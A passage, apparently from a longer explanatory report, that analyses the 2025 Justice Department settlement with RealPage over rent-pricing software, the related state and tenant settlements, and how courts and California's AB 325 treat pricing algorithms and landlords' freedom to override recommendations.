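The Justice Department and RealPage filed a proposed judgment on 24 November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains which allegation each term is meant to address. The table separates terms that protect the landlord's choice from those that restrict data. Two of the terms that protect choice also change the software's design.

| Alleged practice | What the judgment requires | Mainly about |
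|---|---|---|
| Managers had to justify each rejection to an adviser | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede overrides | Choice |
| Advisers pressed landlords to accept | RealPage may not require acceptance, reward landlords for it, or reward its own staff for obtaining it | Choice |
| Automatic acceptance came with default limits | Each landlord must set its own limits | Choice |
| Daily limits favoured increases | Limits on increases and decreases must be equal, and the landlord sets them | Choice and design |
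| The floor was hard and the ceiling soft | Landlords must be able to let recommendations go as far below the floor as above the ceiling | Choice and design |
| The sold-out guardrail used competitors' highest rent | It may use only the building's own information | Data |
| Recommendations used competitors' confidential data | RealPage may not use such data to calculate a rent, with narrow exceptions | Data |
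| RealPage trained its models on competitors' data | The data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in force | Data |

If competitors' rents range from $1,500 to $2,000 and a landlord allows the software to go 10% beyond that range, the software must be able to recommend any rent from $1,350 to $2,200. RealPage must also stop lowering the software's target for the number of apartments to let, so the landlord in the earlier example could get a recommendation of $1,400.

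The terms on choice leave landlords a lot of room, because the judgment does not ban automatic acceptance or restrict how wide the limits can be. A landlord could enter the old defaults of 3% and 8%, or much wider limits, and never look at a recommendation again. But someone at the landlord's company would have chosen those limits and could be asked to explain them.

Landlords can also use the software to record why their staff rejected a price. These records can help a landlord learn when its managers are right to reject the model's price. But a regional manager could also use them to discourage overrides, as RealPage's advisers allegedly did. The judgment restricts RealPage rather than how landlords supervise their own staff.

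Advisers can still discuss rents with individual landlords if they use only public data and that landlord's own data. At meetings with several landlords, RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies or trends based on confidential data.

A monitor checks that RealPage complies with the judgment. The government chooses the monitor, subject to the court's approval, and RealPage pays. The monitor can inspect the software's code and documents showing how it calculates rents, which matters because a landlord cannot tell from a recommended price whose leases went into it. The monitor's appointment lasts three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

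### Would free choice be enough without the limits on data?

Suppose two buildings on the same street both charge $2,000 for a one-bedroom apartment, and demand falls. Neither manager knows what the other's new tenants are paying. Each worries about losing tenants to the other building and would cut the rent to $1,850.

Now both managers use software that has access to the signed leases in both buildings and recommends a rent of $1,960. Either manager can override the recommendation with one click, without having to explain why. But both see that the software forecasts a full building at $1,960, and they accept. Both chose freely, and tenants pay $110 a month more than they would have without the software.

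The terms on choice would therefore do little for competition by themselves. They help tenants only if managers have a reason to reject the recommended price, and managers have little reason to do so when it earns them more. The laboratory sellers who disrupted a price-raising algorithm by following only some of its advice are a poor guide to how managers would act, because most of them did not do it to help buyers.

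The limits on data would achieve more by themselves. If the software has data only on the leases in one building, it cannot pass on a neighbour's rents, even if the manager accepts every recommendation. It would still be bad management to make it hard for her to reject a price, because she may know about something missing from the data, such as a broken lift. But that would be a problem between the landlord, its staff and its software supplier rather than between competitors.

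Data limits alone would leave some gaps. The software may use public information, including advertised rents, and if most landlords in a city use the same product, their rents could still move together. A hard floor based on advertised rents would stop all of them from going below it, so the terms that let landlords change such limits are useful.

In comments sent to the government in February 2026, the American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that favours stronger antitrust enforcement, questioned whether the settlement would stop RealPage from acting as an "algorithmic cartel manager" (American Antitrust Institute, *AAI Files Comments with DOJ on Proposed RealPage Settlement*, 2026). The government received eight public comments and told the court that it still supported the judgment (Federal Register, *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments*, 2026).

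### Where the cases stood in December 2026

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that the company had already made the platform changes it agreed to.

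When the government settles an antitrust case, the court checks only whether the settlement is in the public interest, and it gives the government broad discretion. The judge's approval therefore does not mean that he agreed with either side about who set the rents.

The settlement also covers only the federal government's claims. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, RealPage argued that the settlement left the states with nothing to sue over, and the states asked the court to reject that argument. Some landlords have settled with the states separately. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million and that a judge entered the judgment in June 2026.

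The federal government has also continued to settle with landlords. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, filed in July, puts some of the same duties on the user of the software. Willow Bridge may not use another company's pricing software that requires or financially rewards acceptance of its recommendations. The software also may not contain a price floor, unless Willow Bridge or the building's owner chose the floor manually and did not base it on other owners' confidential data. Willow Bridge can, however, use any product that complies with the RealPage judgment.

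Tenants had meanwhile sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers, and a federal court in Tennessee handled the cases together. In October 2026 the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* explains to tenants that the defendants who settled deny wrongdoing and that the court did not decide who was right.

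These private settlements prevent the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington state and the District of Columbia from seeking compensation for residents whose claims the settlements cover, but the attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

A judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the 29 March 2027 date for an antitrust trial of RealPage and landlords, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. The jury might have been among the first to consider the landlords' freedom to refuse recommended rents. The settlements have changed how the software works and compensated tenants, but they leave open whether a landlord who accepts a recommended rent is deciding independently.

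### Sellers of other goods

US courts have long held that sellers can break the law by agreeing on a price, even if none of them has to charge it. In 1960 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an association of Plymouth car dealers in northern California who had agreed on a list price. The dealers bargained with customers and often sold for less, but the court held that agreeing on the starting point was still illegal.

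That rule is harder to apply to software, because its users may never have agreed on anything with each other. In a case about casino hotels, the plaintiffs allege that each hotel used the same pricing software because it knew the others had agreed to do so. The Department of Justice filed a statement in that case stressing the practical importance of how courts treat pricing algorithms. If the plaintiffs could prove the agreement, the hotels' freedom to change the recommended prices might protect them no better than bargaining protected the car dealers.

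In August 2025, a federal appeals court issued a ruling more favourable to sellers in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. The court held that the licences did not restrain competition for hotel rooms. The hotels did not have to follow the software's recommendations. By the time of the appeal, the plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and they did not claim that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another. Being free to reject the recommendations helped the hotels, but the ruling does not show that this would have been enough if they had pooled their data, as RealPage's customers allegedly did.

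California has since passed a law that covers almost any product or service. Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to pricing software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using such software as part of an illegal agreement and separately bans coercing someone into adopting a recommended price. New York's 2025 law on pricing algorithms covers only residential rents.

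Under the Californian law, freedom to override the software's prices is a good defence against a claim of coercion, but not against proof of an illegal agreement. The law does not define coercion, so a court might have to decide whether it includes demanding a written reason for each rejected price, or reporting the rejection to the manager's boss. A supplier can avoid the question by making a price as easy to reject as to accept.

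The metals supplier's copies learned from its own salespeople's quotes, so they would probably not count as common pricing software. That would change if the developer sold the same tool to a rival and trained it on both companies' quotes. Each salesperson could still reject the suggested price with one click, but that price would now contain information from a competitor, and nothing on her screen would show it.
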